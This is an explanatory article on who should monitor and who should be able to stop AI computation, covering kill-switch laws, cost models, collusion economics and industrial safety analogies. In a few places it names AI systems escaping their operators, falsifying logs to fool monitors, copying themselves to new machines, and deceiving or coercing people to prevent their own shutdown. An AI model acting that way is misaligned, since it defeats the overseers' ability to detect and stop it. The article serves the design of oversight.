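# Monitoring and control of AI computation: should the party that watches also be able to stop it?

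## What do watching and stopping AI computation involve?

Monitoring and control of AI computation means observing the computing work that produces and runs AI, and limiting or stopping that work when it is dangerous or unlawful. Some proposals give both powers to one body, while others divide them between separate bodies. This choice affects how quickly computation can be stopped, how easily someone could abuse the power to stop it, and whether outsiders can later find out what happened.

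### Chips, data centres and the two uses of compute

Computing power, or compute for short, comes mostly from specialised chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. AI companies connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, housed in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power lines, cooling equipment and fast network links. Many new AI data centres need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*.

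A developer, the company that makes an AI model, first needs compute for training. In a training run, chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimates that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

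Inference means running a finished model. It happens whenever a chatbot answers or an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to complete tasks with little human involvement, takes an action. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but so many copies run that inference already used most AI compute by early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

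Training a model is easier to find than running one (inference). Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that sites that can only run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than sites that could have trained it. Legislators have concentrated on training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared European, American and British compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

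### What makes compute easy to watch and withhold

Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, whereas chips are physical goods. Sastry and colleagues named four properties of computing hardware that are relevant to monitoring and control, and that arise partly because chips are physical. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep other people from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them from the network or the power supply. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is concentrated, with a single manufacturer making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

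Detection still has gaps. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show which model a data centre is running. Somebody with access to the machines has to check that and report it.

The same 2024 paper divided compute policy into three capacities, a division later writers have often repeated. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, for example through subsidised computing time for universities. Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with rules. Sastry and colleagues used the word "policymaker" for governments, company executives and standard-setting bodies alike, so their division leaves open who should have each capacity. Whether the party that watches should also be able to stop computation is mainly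 a question about visibility and enforcement.

Monitoring is observing what AI computation is going on. Verification is checking a claim about that computation. For example, if a developer states that a run took 9 × 10^24 operations, an inspector can check the figure against independent meter readings. Control is the ability to limit or stop the computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty technical mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its enforcement category is broader than control because it includes penalties such as fines, which may deter the next run but do not stop chips from running.

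Verification is the weakest of the three in practice. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for an international "pause button", warns that enforcement without verification invites people to evade the rules in secret.

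### Five steps from a suspicion to a confirmed stop

Every intervention takes five steps, which can be widely separated. Someone observes the computation, judges whether it is acceptable, orders a stop, carries out the order and confirms that the computation has ended.

Suppose a film-effects studio rents 8,000 AI chips from a cloud company, which leases space in a building that a separate firm operates. The studio has declared that it will use the chips to render video. For ten days they have run at full capacity and the servers have drawn a steady 10 megawatts, which is what 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 3.2 × 10^18. A training run at that rate would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about 36 days.

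Cloud companies are well placed to observe this because they already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

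Judging whether the job should stop takes knowledge beyond the figures. They suggest training, but the studio may be training a harmless video model and may have filled in the form badly. A government AI office checks its register of declared training runs and finds that nobody declared this one, so its staff conclude that the job should stop until the studio explains it. The office may have no power to command anyone, so it applies to a court, which issues a shutdown order, a binding instruction to limit or stop a computation. The cloud company's night desk does not answer, so the building's operator, which controls the electricity, carries out the order by switching off the racks. An independent auditor then reads the power meter and checks whether the studio has moved the job to another provider.

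That last step is easy to neglect. *AI's kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion article on business use of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, even though the agent's dashboard shows no activity.

The invented case involved five bodies. Under a different contract, the cloud company could have done everything alone within minutes by suspending the account and checking its own meters. Either arrangement can lead to a spurious stop, which the facts did not warrant, through a mistake, an abuse of power or an attack. It can also lead to a blocked stop, where a warranted stop does not happen because someone suppressed the alarm or refused the order.

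The monitor observes and reports, and the controller can limit or stop the computation. Either can be given the job of judgement, and much of the disagreement over roles is about which of them should have it. Control can also be divided between a party that orders a limit or stop and a party that carries it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would divide it this way. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order the developers to use it.

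Legal authority to stop AI computation may be missing more often than the technical means. The legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents in *The Law of Stop* (2026) and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The proportions depend on how Perez classified the incidents, but they are a reason to treat the order to stop as a separate step rather than a formality before the technical shutdown.

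### Who can see and who can stop

The people who can shut down an AI system are often not the people who built it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes shutdown as possible at several "intervention levels", from chips and buildings to software and communication networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

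Stops at the same level can be narrow or broad. On a network, an engineer can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, the operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site. A broader stop interrupts more legitimate work, so Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Restricting an account or blocking an address may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

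The following parties are the main candidates for watching AI computation, stopping it, or both. Each entry describes what the party can ordinarily do today, not what a future law or chip design might let it do.

| Party | What it can already see | What it can already stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Its own training runs, models and staff accounts | Its own runs and models, but not copies on hardware it does not control |
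| Compute provider | Each customer's chip-hours, power draw and network traffic | Any customer's account or machines within its own cloud |
| Chipmaker | Sales, and the activity of chips where customers share it | New sales; running work only through tools that customers install |
| Data-centre operator | Electricity use and equipment at its site | Power or network links to a rack, a hall or the site |
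| Government agency | Company reports, inspection results and outside signs such as heat | Little by its own hand; it orders others to act where the law allows |
| Independent auditor | The records and machines that a company or law opens to it | Nothing |
| International body | Public information and whatever states choose to share | Nothing |

The developer knows the most about what a computation is for, so its engineers can tell a planned experiment from a runaway agent, a difference that a power meter cannot show. But the company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to users, and once another firm runs a copy on its own machines, the developer may be unable to stop it.

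Compute providers see less of the content but more of the customers. Researchers have proposed that they combine security, record-keeping, verification and enforcement. However, each provider sees only what happens on its own cloud, and a customer can split a large job among several providers.

Chipmakers could use their hardware to watch or stop computation, but they mostly do not. Nvidia's H100 contains counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, not for reporting to an outside authority. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that on 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched Sentry, hardware-level protection that aims to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. A more intrusive idea is the operating licence, a signed permission that expires. A chip without a valid licence slows down or stops working.

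Government agencies depend on others to stop AI computation. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The possible responses they describe start with the developer's own monitoring, followed by disconnection by cloud companies, data-centre operators and internet carriers, with cutting power from the grid as a last resort. Even cutting grid power may not stop the system, because data centres have backup generators. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

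Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone must know before ordering an intervention: where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The party monitoring the computation usually knows where the incident comes from, while the measure's owner knows what the measure will do. Someone has to combine what they know, and the more organisations this knowledge is spread across, the more this depends on contacts made in advance.

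### Three arrangements and three tests

In a single-party arrangement, one body both monitors and controls the computation. For example, the cloud company notices the studio's job and suspends the account itself. A split arrangement gives these roles to different bodies, so the cloud company reports the job, but only a government agency can have it stopped. In a joint arrangement, several bodies share a power and can use it only if a set number of them agree. The studio's cluster might shut down only if two of the cloud company, the agency and an auditor approve.

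AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, compares chips controlled jointly by several parties to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The parties can share control while a single party monitors, or they can share both roles. Any one party can block a stop if stopping requires unanimous consent, or force a stop if continuing requires it.

One test of these arrangements is trust, meaning how much everyone else must rely on a party's honesty and competence, and how much damage that party could do if it proves dishonest or incompetent. Auditability is whether an outsider can later establish what the monitor saw, who ordered what, and whether the chips really stopped. Resistance to tampering is how hard it is to falsify observations, forge an order or suppress a genuine one. The attacker could be a hacker, a disloyal employee or the AI system itself, which might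 give its operators false logs.

Two cryptographic tools help with the second and third tests. To make a digital signature, a sender combines a message with a secret key and attaches the result to the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The check fails if a single character changes. A data-centre operator could use a signature to tell a genuine shutdown order from a forgery, as long as nobody has stolen the agency's key.

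Attestation applies the same method to hardware. A chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about its identity, settings or software, and an auditor compares the statement with a list of approved values. In the studio's case, attestation could show which software the servers had loaded, but not whether the studio intended to do harm with it.

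## What is lost when the watcher has to call someone else?

When the monitor cannot stop a computation itself, it has to pass its findings to a separate controller. That takes time, loses some of what the monitor knows, and gives the controller a chance to refuse. These drawbacks are the main argument for having one party both monitor and control.

### The costs of a handover

In the film studio case, going through a government office, a court and the building's operator could have taken days instead of minutes. Colgan and colleagues describe how a stop can fail when it depends on a data-centre operator, which may be unwilling, out of reach or compromised. A court order could overcome these obstacles, but would add further delay.

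The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, allows for delays before any order. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company could stop its own system sooner, but if it chose not to, the government might not learn of the incident for two weeks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He is a critic predicting the effects of a bill that was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu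 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but the 15-day limit gives his doubt some support.

Detail gets lost too. The cloud company's engineer has seen ten days of power readings and network traffic, and may remember that the same customer opened three accounts last month. The report to the agency might contain only the customer's name, the number of chips and a sentence of explanation. An official who wants to know more must either ask, which adds delay, or decide without knowing. The engineer also knows which servers can be disconnected without disturbing other customers. An official who doesn't know this may order a broader stop than necessary.

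A separate controller can also refuse to act or fail to decide. Colgan and colleagues write that a shutdown can fail because people don't agree quickly enough that an AI system is out of control. They add that a capable system could cause such a failure by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. If two bodies must both agree to a shutdown, the system needs to mislead only one of them to prevent it. Giving a developer both powers would not prevent every refusal, because it may still be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons.

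The remaining advantage of having one body both monitor and control is that it is clear who to blame for a failure. If the roles are split, the monitor can say that it sent a warning and the controller can say that the warning was too vague to act on, and both may be telling the truth. If one body had both the information and the power to stop the computation, an investigator only has to ask why it did not use them.

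### How long is a second opinion worth waiting for?

A separate controller may notice that an alarm is false and prevent an unnecessary stop. Without that benefit, the drawbacks above would be reason enough to let the watcher stop the computation itself. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate when the second check is worth the delay.

Suppose that an alarm is true with probability p. If it is true, the computation does h dollars of harm every hour until someone stops it. If it is false, stopping the computation costs c dollars. A separate controller takes d hours to decide and correctly dismisses a share s of the false alarms. A single party stops the computation at once whenever an alarm sounds. The average cost per alarm is then:

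- single party: (1 − p) × c
- split roles: p × h × d + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × c

The single party pays for every false alarm. The split arrangement pays for the harm done while the controller decides, and for the false alarms that the controller fails to catch. Splitting the roles is therefore cheaper when

p × h × d < (1 − p) × s × c

Suppose one alarm in ten is true, a false stop costs $10 million, and the controller catches 80% of false alarms. The controller's check then avoids an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $7.2 million, in false stops per alarm. If a true alarm means $2 million of harm an hour, each hour of waiting costs $200,000 on average, so the controller can take up to 36 hours before the check costs more than it saves. If the harm is $50 million an hour, the limit is about 1.4 hours.

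One true alarm in ten is not especially pessimistic. Imagine that one in every 200 large jobs is an undeclared training run, and that the detection software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, roughly the error rate implied by the accuracy that Ansari cites. Among 200 jobs, the software would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones. Better detection would make the second look less valuable, as these break-even delays show:

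| Share of alarms that are true | Harm of $2 million an hour | Harm of $50 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 36 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 10 minutes |

A 15-day (360-hour) wait for a company's report would be tolerable in only one of the table's six cases, the one with the least reliable alarms and the slower harm.

The calculation so far assumes that the controller's only mistake is letting a false alarm through, but it may also refuse a warranted stop. Let r be the probability that it does so, and T the number of extra hours before someone reverses the refusal. The average delay for a true alarm then grows from d to d + r × T. If the controller wrongly refuses 5% of the time and each refusal lasts another 72 hours, this adds 3.6 hours. At $2 million an hour that matters little, since the time the controller can take falls only from 36 hours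 to 32.4. At $50 million an hour the controller had only 1.4 hours to begin with, so the split arrangement is worse even if the controller answers instantly. It can break even only if the controller wrongly refuses less than 2% of the time.

The model uses a steady rate of harm, which suits some cases better than others. An agent that is copying itself to new machines may do little damage in its first hour and a great deal in its tenth. An undeclared training run may do no harm until it finishes and someone copies the trained model, so its controller has until then to stop it. In the studio's case, the run would need 36 days to reach the European threshold, and an official who spent two of those days on the telephone would lose little. The argument for letting the watcher also stop the computation is much stronger when an agent is already attacking other people's systems.

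The second look can also come from within the same organisation. A cloud company could have a colleague check each alarm before its engineer suspends an account. If the colleague catches half of the false alarms in ten minutes, only the other half can justify an outside controller's longer delay. However, the model assumes that everyone is honest, so it doesn't count the harm a single party could do by inventing an alarm or ignoring one.

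### One loop, separate from the plant

Engineers in other industries have combined monitoring and stopping in one system for decades. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety instrumented systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants. The standard definition of such a system, given in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, is a combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. In a chemical reactor, for example, a sensor measures the pressure and a logic solver compares the reading with a limit. If the pressure is too high, a final element, such as a shut-off valve, cuts the flow of material without anyone having to call someone else. The system brings the process to a safe state when "predetermined conditions are violated", as Process Online's *Safety instrumented systems* puts it.

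A plant also has an ordinary control system, which adjusts valves and heaters all day to keep production going. The safety system is separate from it, according to *Functional Safety*, a page from Emerson, which sells such equipment. They are separate because a fault in the ordinary control system could drive up the reactor's pressure, and a safety function that relied on the same faulty equipment could fail at the same moment.

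The monitor and the controller can therefore be one unit, separate from whatever runs the process. For AI, the equivalent of the plant's control system is the developer or customer whose computation is running. A safety loop would need its own meters and switch, which that party could not alter. Unlike a split between monitor and controller, this separation does not require a handover in the middle of an emergency.

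IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how to manage such systems. Much of the work comes before any alarm. IEC (2003) requires a plant to name the people or organisations responsible for each phase of the system's life and to tell them their responsibilities. A team with at least one senior member from outside the design team must assess the system before the hazard is present. The plant must also have a procedure for auditing compliance, which covers how independent the auditors are from the people doing the work.

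Under the standard, engineers also set a target for how often the system may fail dangerously, for example by not acting when it should. A proposal for an AI shutdown could set a similar target for blocked stops. Engineers also carry out proof tests to find hidden faults, and a shutdown mechanism that nobody has tested would not meet this standard of care. Proof tests remain part of the later edition described in iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016+AMD1:2017 CSV*.

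The comparison has limits. IEC's rule requires the assessment team to include someone from outside the design team, but that person may work for the same company, so a plant's owner can still have a strong influence on its own safety system. A customer may also disguise a training run, and an AI agent may falsify its logs, whereas a gas does not deceive the people measuring its pressure. Engineers can often work out the pressure at which a vessel becomes dangerous, but nobody has an equally good threshold for AI computation.

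### A rule published in advance

Stock exchanges use a fixed rule to stop trading when prices collapse. They introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 23% in a day, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* Trading now halts when the S&P 500, a broader index, falls by 7%, 13% and 20%, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government page for investors. The exchanges calculate the levels each day from the previous day's close, so if the index closed at 6,000, trading would halt the next day at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

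Stock market circuit breakers halt trading automatically. A 7% fall before 3:25 in the afternoon stops trading for 15 minutes, but a later one does not, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. A 20% fall closes the markets until the next day. *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker Moomoo, counts only five halts, one in October 1997 and four at the 7% level in March 2020.

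People still exercise judgement, but they do it when they write the rule. The thresholds were 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow until February 2013, according to the announcement of the change by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and the SEC approved the new rules before they took effect. On the day of a crash, nobody at an exchange has to decide whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading, and a powerful investor has nobody to lobby. A fixed rule therefore reduces the main danger of letting the same party watch and stop, which is that it will use its discretion badly.

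A similar rule for compute could require a cloud company to pause any undeclared job when it reaches 10^24 operations, which the studio's cluster would do in about 3.6 days. But the rule would also pause a studio that really was rendering video, because it depends only on the number of operations, not their purpose. A dishonest studio could split its job between two providers and stay below the threshold at both. Circuit breakers avoid this second problem because they are triggered by a single public index, the S&P 500.

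The shutdown powers now proposed depend much more on judgement. California's recommendations of November 2026 would allow a shutdown in an "emergency", and the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, refers to a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, points out that neither phrase is a measurement. One trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act does use numbers. It covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. But at $2 million an hour, the damage would take 50 hours to reach $100 million, longer than the model's entire 36-hour allowance. The bill's other triggers, such as an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, could apply sooner, but someone would have to judge whether they had been met.

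### Hold first, review later

In a design between the single-party and split arrangements, the monitor can pause a computation at once, but only for a short, fixed time. During the pause, another party reviews the case and decides whether to stop the computation for longer. For the studio, the cloud company could freeze the job for 12 hours while the government office checked its register and called the studio.

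Suppose that an unnecessary pause costs $1 million and that the other numbers stay as they were, with one true alarm in ten. Ignoring wrongful refusals, the average cost per alarm is:

| Arrangement | Harm of $2 million an hour | Harm of $50 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Single party stops at once | $9 million | $9 million |
| Separate controller decides after 12 hours | $4.2 million | $61.8 million |
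| 12-hour hold, then review | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

The hold does best because no harm builds up while the reviewer decides, but it does not protect against wrong decisions. If the reviewer wrongly releases 5% of the dangerous computations and each then runs for 72 hours, the cost of the hold rises to $3.4 million in the slower case and $20.7 million in the faster one. For the fastest harms, a single party that stops the computation immediately is then cheaper than the hold again.

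The low cost of a pause is also an assumption. Engineers can usually save the state of a training run and continue later, losing little more than chip time. But interrupting a model that hospitals or banks are using may be expensive, even for an hour.

Repeated holds are the weak point of this design. Ten unnecessary pauses at $1 million each cost as much as one full spurious stop, and the party that orders them may never face a review. In securities law, for example, Congress allowed the SEC to suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a prior hearing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Commission issued one ten-day order after another and kept Canadian Javelin's shares suspended for more than a year. It issued the first order in November 1973, apparently because of allegedly misleading press releases.

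Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, challenged the orders and argued his own case before the U.S. Supreme Court. He said there had been 37 orders. When a justice asked whether there was any limit to the number of renewals, the Commission's lawyer answered that courts could intervene if the Commission abused its discretion. Sloan won 9–0, The New Republic recalls. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, the Court rejected the view that the Commission could keep renewing a suspension without new circumstances. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but doubted that the law was so clear. He noted that a Senate committee had expected the Commission to use a different procedure for long cases.

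A law on AI computation could include that limit. The monitor might be allowed to hold a job once on a given set of facts, and only the reviewer could extend the hold. Circuit breakers have a similar restriction. Once a 7% fall has halted trading, a rebound and another 7% fall on the same day do not halt it again, and only the 13% threshold can. The law would also have to say whether the hold lapses or continues if the reviewer does not answer. A slow reviewer can cause a blocked stop if the hold lapses, or prolong a spurious one if it continues.

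Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would stay in force by default, because the bill sets no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the order would remain in effect in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. To get a review by anyone else, the company would have to go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

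## Why not trust one party with both powers?

A party that both watches and stops computation can act quickly, but the calculations above assume it is honest. It may hide a job that would be expensive to stop, take money to keep quiet, stop a rival's job without cause, or slant its reports to defend a stop it has already made. The film studio's job shows that the motives for this are ordinary.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the studio's 8,000 chips earn the cloud company $384,000 a day. If the company's engineers recognise a training run on the tenth day and suspend the account, the company loses about $10 million in rent for the 26 days left before the run reaches the European threshold. Even without a bribe, that loss could lead the company to decide that the readings are inconclusive.

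The studio might also reward silence with money or a job. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a model in which a firm may do better by promising regulators lucrative jobs than by paying them secretly, because everyone can see that the firm rewards leniency. Economists call this kind of industry influence over a regulator "capture".

A party with both powers could also stop a computation without good reason. Some cloud companies train AI models, and one of them could suspend a rival's account in the middle of an important run and call it a safety measure. A government could do the same to a company that had criticised it. The victim would find the abuse hard to prove because the party that ordered the stop would also hold the monitoring data.

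A party that has stopped a computation also has a stake in the decision looking justified. An engineer who suspended the studio will be reluctant to report later that it was only rendering video. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, describes a related result by Dewatripont and Tirole. An investigator whose reward depends on the decision has no reason to keep looking after finding evidence for one side, because evidence for the other side could only undo the decision. Two investigators, each looking for evidence for one side, have better incentives.

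### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) provides the standard economic model of a watcher who colludes with the party it watches. A principal, such as a government, uses a supervisor to check that an agent follows its rules. If the agent gains more from concealment than the supervisor gains from reporting, the two can make a deal at the principal's expense. Tirole argued that such deals can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the communication within an organisation.

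The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent's largest bribe would be worth to the supervisor. Laffont gives formulas for what this costs with one regulator and with two. Suppose finishing the run is worth $20 million to the studio, so it would pay up to that much for silence, and that a $20 million bribe is worth only $10 million to whoever takes it, because illegal payments are hard to hide and to spend. The government then has to offer a reward of $10 million.

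Network traffic and power readings can each prove that an undeclared training run is under way. Both contain proof in 60% of cases, only the traffic does in 10%, only the power readings do in 10%, and neither does in 20%. A single watcher with access to both therefore has proof in 80% of cases. Keeping that watcher honest costs $10 million when it has proof, which averages 0.8 × $10 million, or $8 million, per undeclared run.

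Now one watcher sees the traffic and another sees the power readings, and neither knows what the other has found. The government promises $10 million only for proof that the other watcher does not report. A watcher who finds proof in the traffic knows there is a one-in-seven chance (0.1 ÷ 0.7) that the power readings contain none. Silence helps the studio only in that case, which is also the only case where an honest report earns the reward. The bribe and the reward are therefore worth the same to the watcher, and adding one dollar to the reward makes honesty the better choice. The government pays only in the 20% of cases where one watcher alone has proof, so the average cost falls to $2 million.

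Laffont and Martimort (1999) developed the theory behind this saving in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. They showed that splitting tasks and monitoring technologies among potentially corrupt regulators can leave each less room to make deals with the firm. The saving in the example comes entirely from the 60% of cases in which both sources contain proof. If the sources never exposed the same run, neither watcher could reveal that the other had kept quiet, and adding a second watcher would save nothing. The saving also disappears if the watchers can share their findings before they deal with the studio, which takes the cost back to $8 million.

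The second look can come from an outsider who checks only some of the time. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with a manager, to external auditors, who are expensive but never collude, and finds that the best contract may call for external audits at random. Suppose an external auditor checks one job in five. A cloud company that has taken the $10 million bribe to stay silent then has a 20% chance of being exposed, so the bribe isn't worthwhile if exposure would cost the company more than $50 million in fines and lost business.

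Kofman and Lawarree also show why heavier penalties for the manager are not a simple remedy. If the studio faced a $20 million fine on top of losing its run, it would pay up to $40 million for silence, so the reward for honesty would have to double.

*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) studies a firm that may neglect safety. Monitors can inspect the firm before an accident and investigate it afterwards. If the same body does both, the firm can spread its bribes over more situations, and smaller bribes are proportionally easier to conceal. A separate investigator may uncover the earlier bribe as well as the neglect. In this model, separation makes it harder for the firm to bribe its monitors, but it makes no difference if every monitor is honest.

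### A second watcher is not a separate switch

Most of these models divide information among monitors. Taking the power to stop a job away from the only monitor is a different change, and it doesn't solve the bribery problem. If only the cloud company can see the studio's readings, the studio can bribe the company not to report them, and a government office with the power to stop the job won't know to use it. The studio also gains a second person to bribe, because paying an official to ignore a report would work just as well as paying an engineer not to send one.

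Laffont's model and that of Hiriart and colleagues also leave out invented alarms, because they assume a monitor can hide proof but cannot forge it. Real power readings are only suggestive, so a cloud company could make a rival's innocent job look suspicious. A separate controller does help here, because the company has to convince someone who gains nothing from stopping the rival's job.

| Failure of a single party | Effect of adding a second watcher | Effect of giving the stop to a separate controller |
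|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet because a stop would cost it money | Helps if the second watcher can see the same job and has no stake in it | Little, since the first party loses the income whoever stops the job |
| Sells its silence | Helps if both can find proof and they do not collude | None, and there is now a controller to bribe as well |
| Stops a rival without cause | Helps afterwards, by providing other readings to compare | Helps beforehand, since someone else must agree |
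| Shades its report to defend its own stop | Helps, since another record exists | Helps, since the monitor did not make the decision |

Some theoretical results even support giving the supervisor more power. Laffont reports a proof, by himself and two colleagues, that when a supervisor and an agent can collude, a principal can do as well by letting the supervisor set the agent's terms as by writing the best possible contract. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, if collusion harms the organisation and the parties have different information. These results cast doubt on the idea that taking a power away from a corruptible supervisor is always an improvement, but they don't show that a cloud company can safely hold both powers.

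### Two keys and separate clerks

Computer scientists reached similar ideas by asking how to limit the damage one person can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and one theft or betrayal is then not enough to unlock it. The paper's examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

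David Clark and David Wilson described "separation of duty" as a way to prevent fraud and error in business records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). When a company buys something, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. With four employees, the records should match what is in the warehouse unless some of them conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the employees at random, so that anyone planning a fraud cannot know whom to recruit.

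A joint arrangement for compute applies the two-key principle to a single act, for example by requiring both an agency and an auditor to sign before a cluster shuts down. A split arrangement is more like the purchasing department's division of tasks. Both make it harder for one dishonest party to cause a spurious stop. But requiring two keys also lets either keyholder block a warranted stop. Each extra key also complicates the design, and the first principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's own list is to keep the design simple.

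Honest mistakes follow the same pattern. Laffont uses a model by Sah and Stiglitz in which two people judge a proposal independently. If each misjudges a job 10% of the time, requiring both to agree to a stop cuts the chance of stopping a harmless job from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of missing a dangerous one from 10% to 19%. If either can order a stop alone, the chance of stopping a harmless job is 19% and the chance of missing a dangerous one is 1%.

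When the two kinds of error are equally likely, requiring agreement is better under Laffont's formula only if false alarms would cost more in total than missed dangers. In the earlier example, one alarm in ten is true, each false stop loses $10 million, and a missed danger does $2 million of harm an hour. False alarms would therefore cost more only if someone would correct a missed stop within 45 hours. With faster harm, the limit is under two hours. For fast harms, requiring agreement is therefore better suited to restarting a computation than to stopping it.

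### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and making it safe. The AEC could inspect reactors and shut them down, but a shutdown would damage the industry it was supposed to build. In the mid-1960s, its experts updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that such an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the results, and released the papers only in 1973. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the AEC's rules assumed.

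Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and development went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The reform separated regulation from promotion, but it left the NRC as a single party that both watches and stops, since it inspects reactors and can order them to close.

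The new agency did use its power in March 1979, when it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had taken over staff, habits and duties from the AEC.

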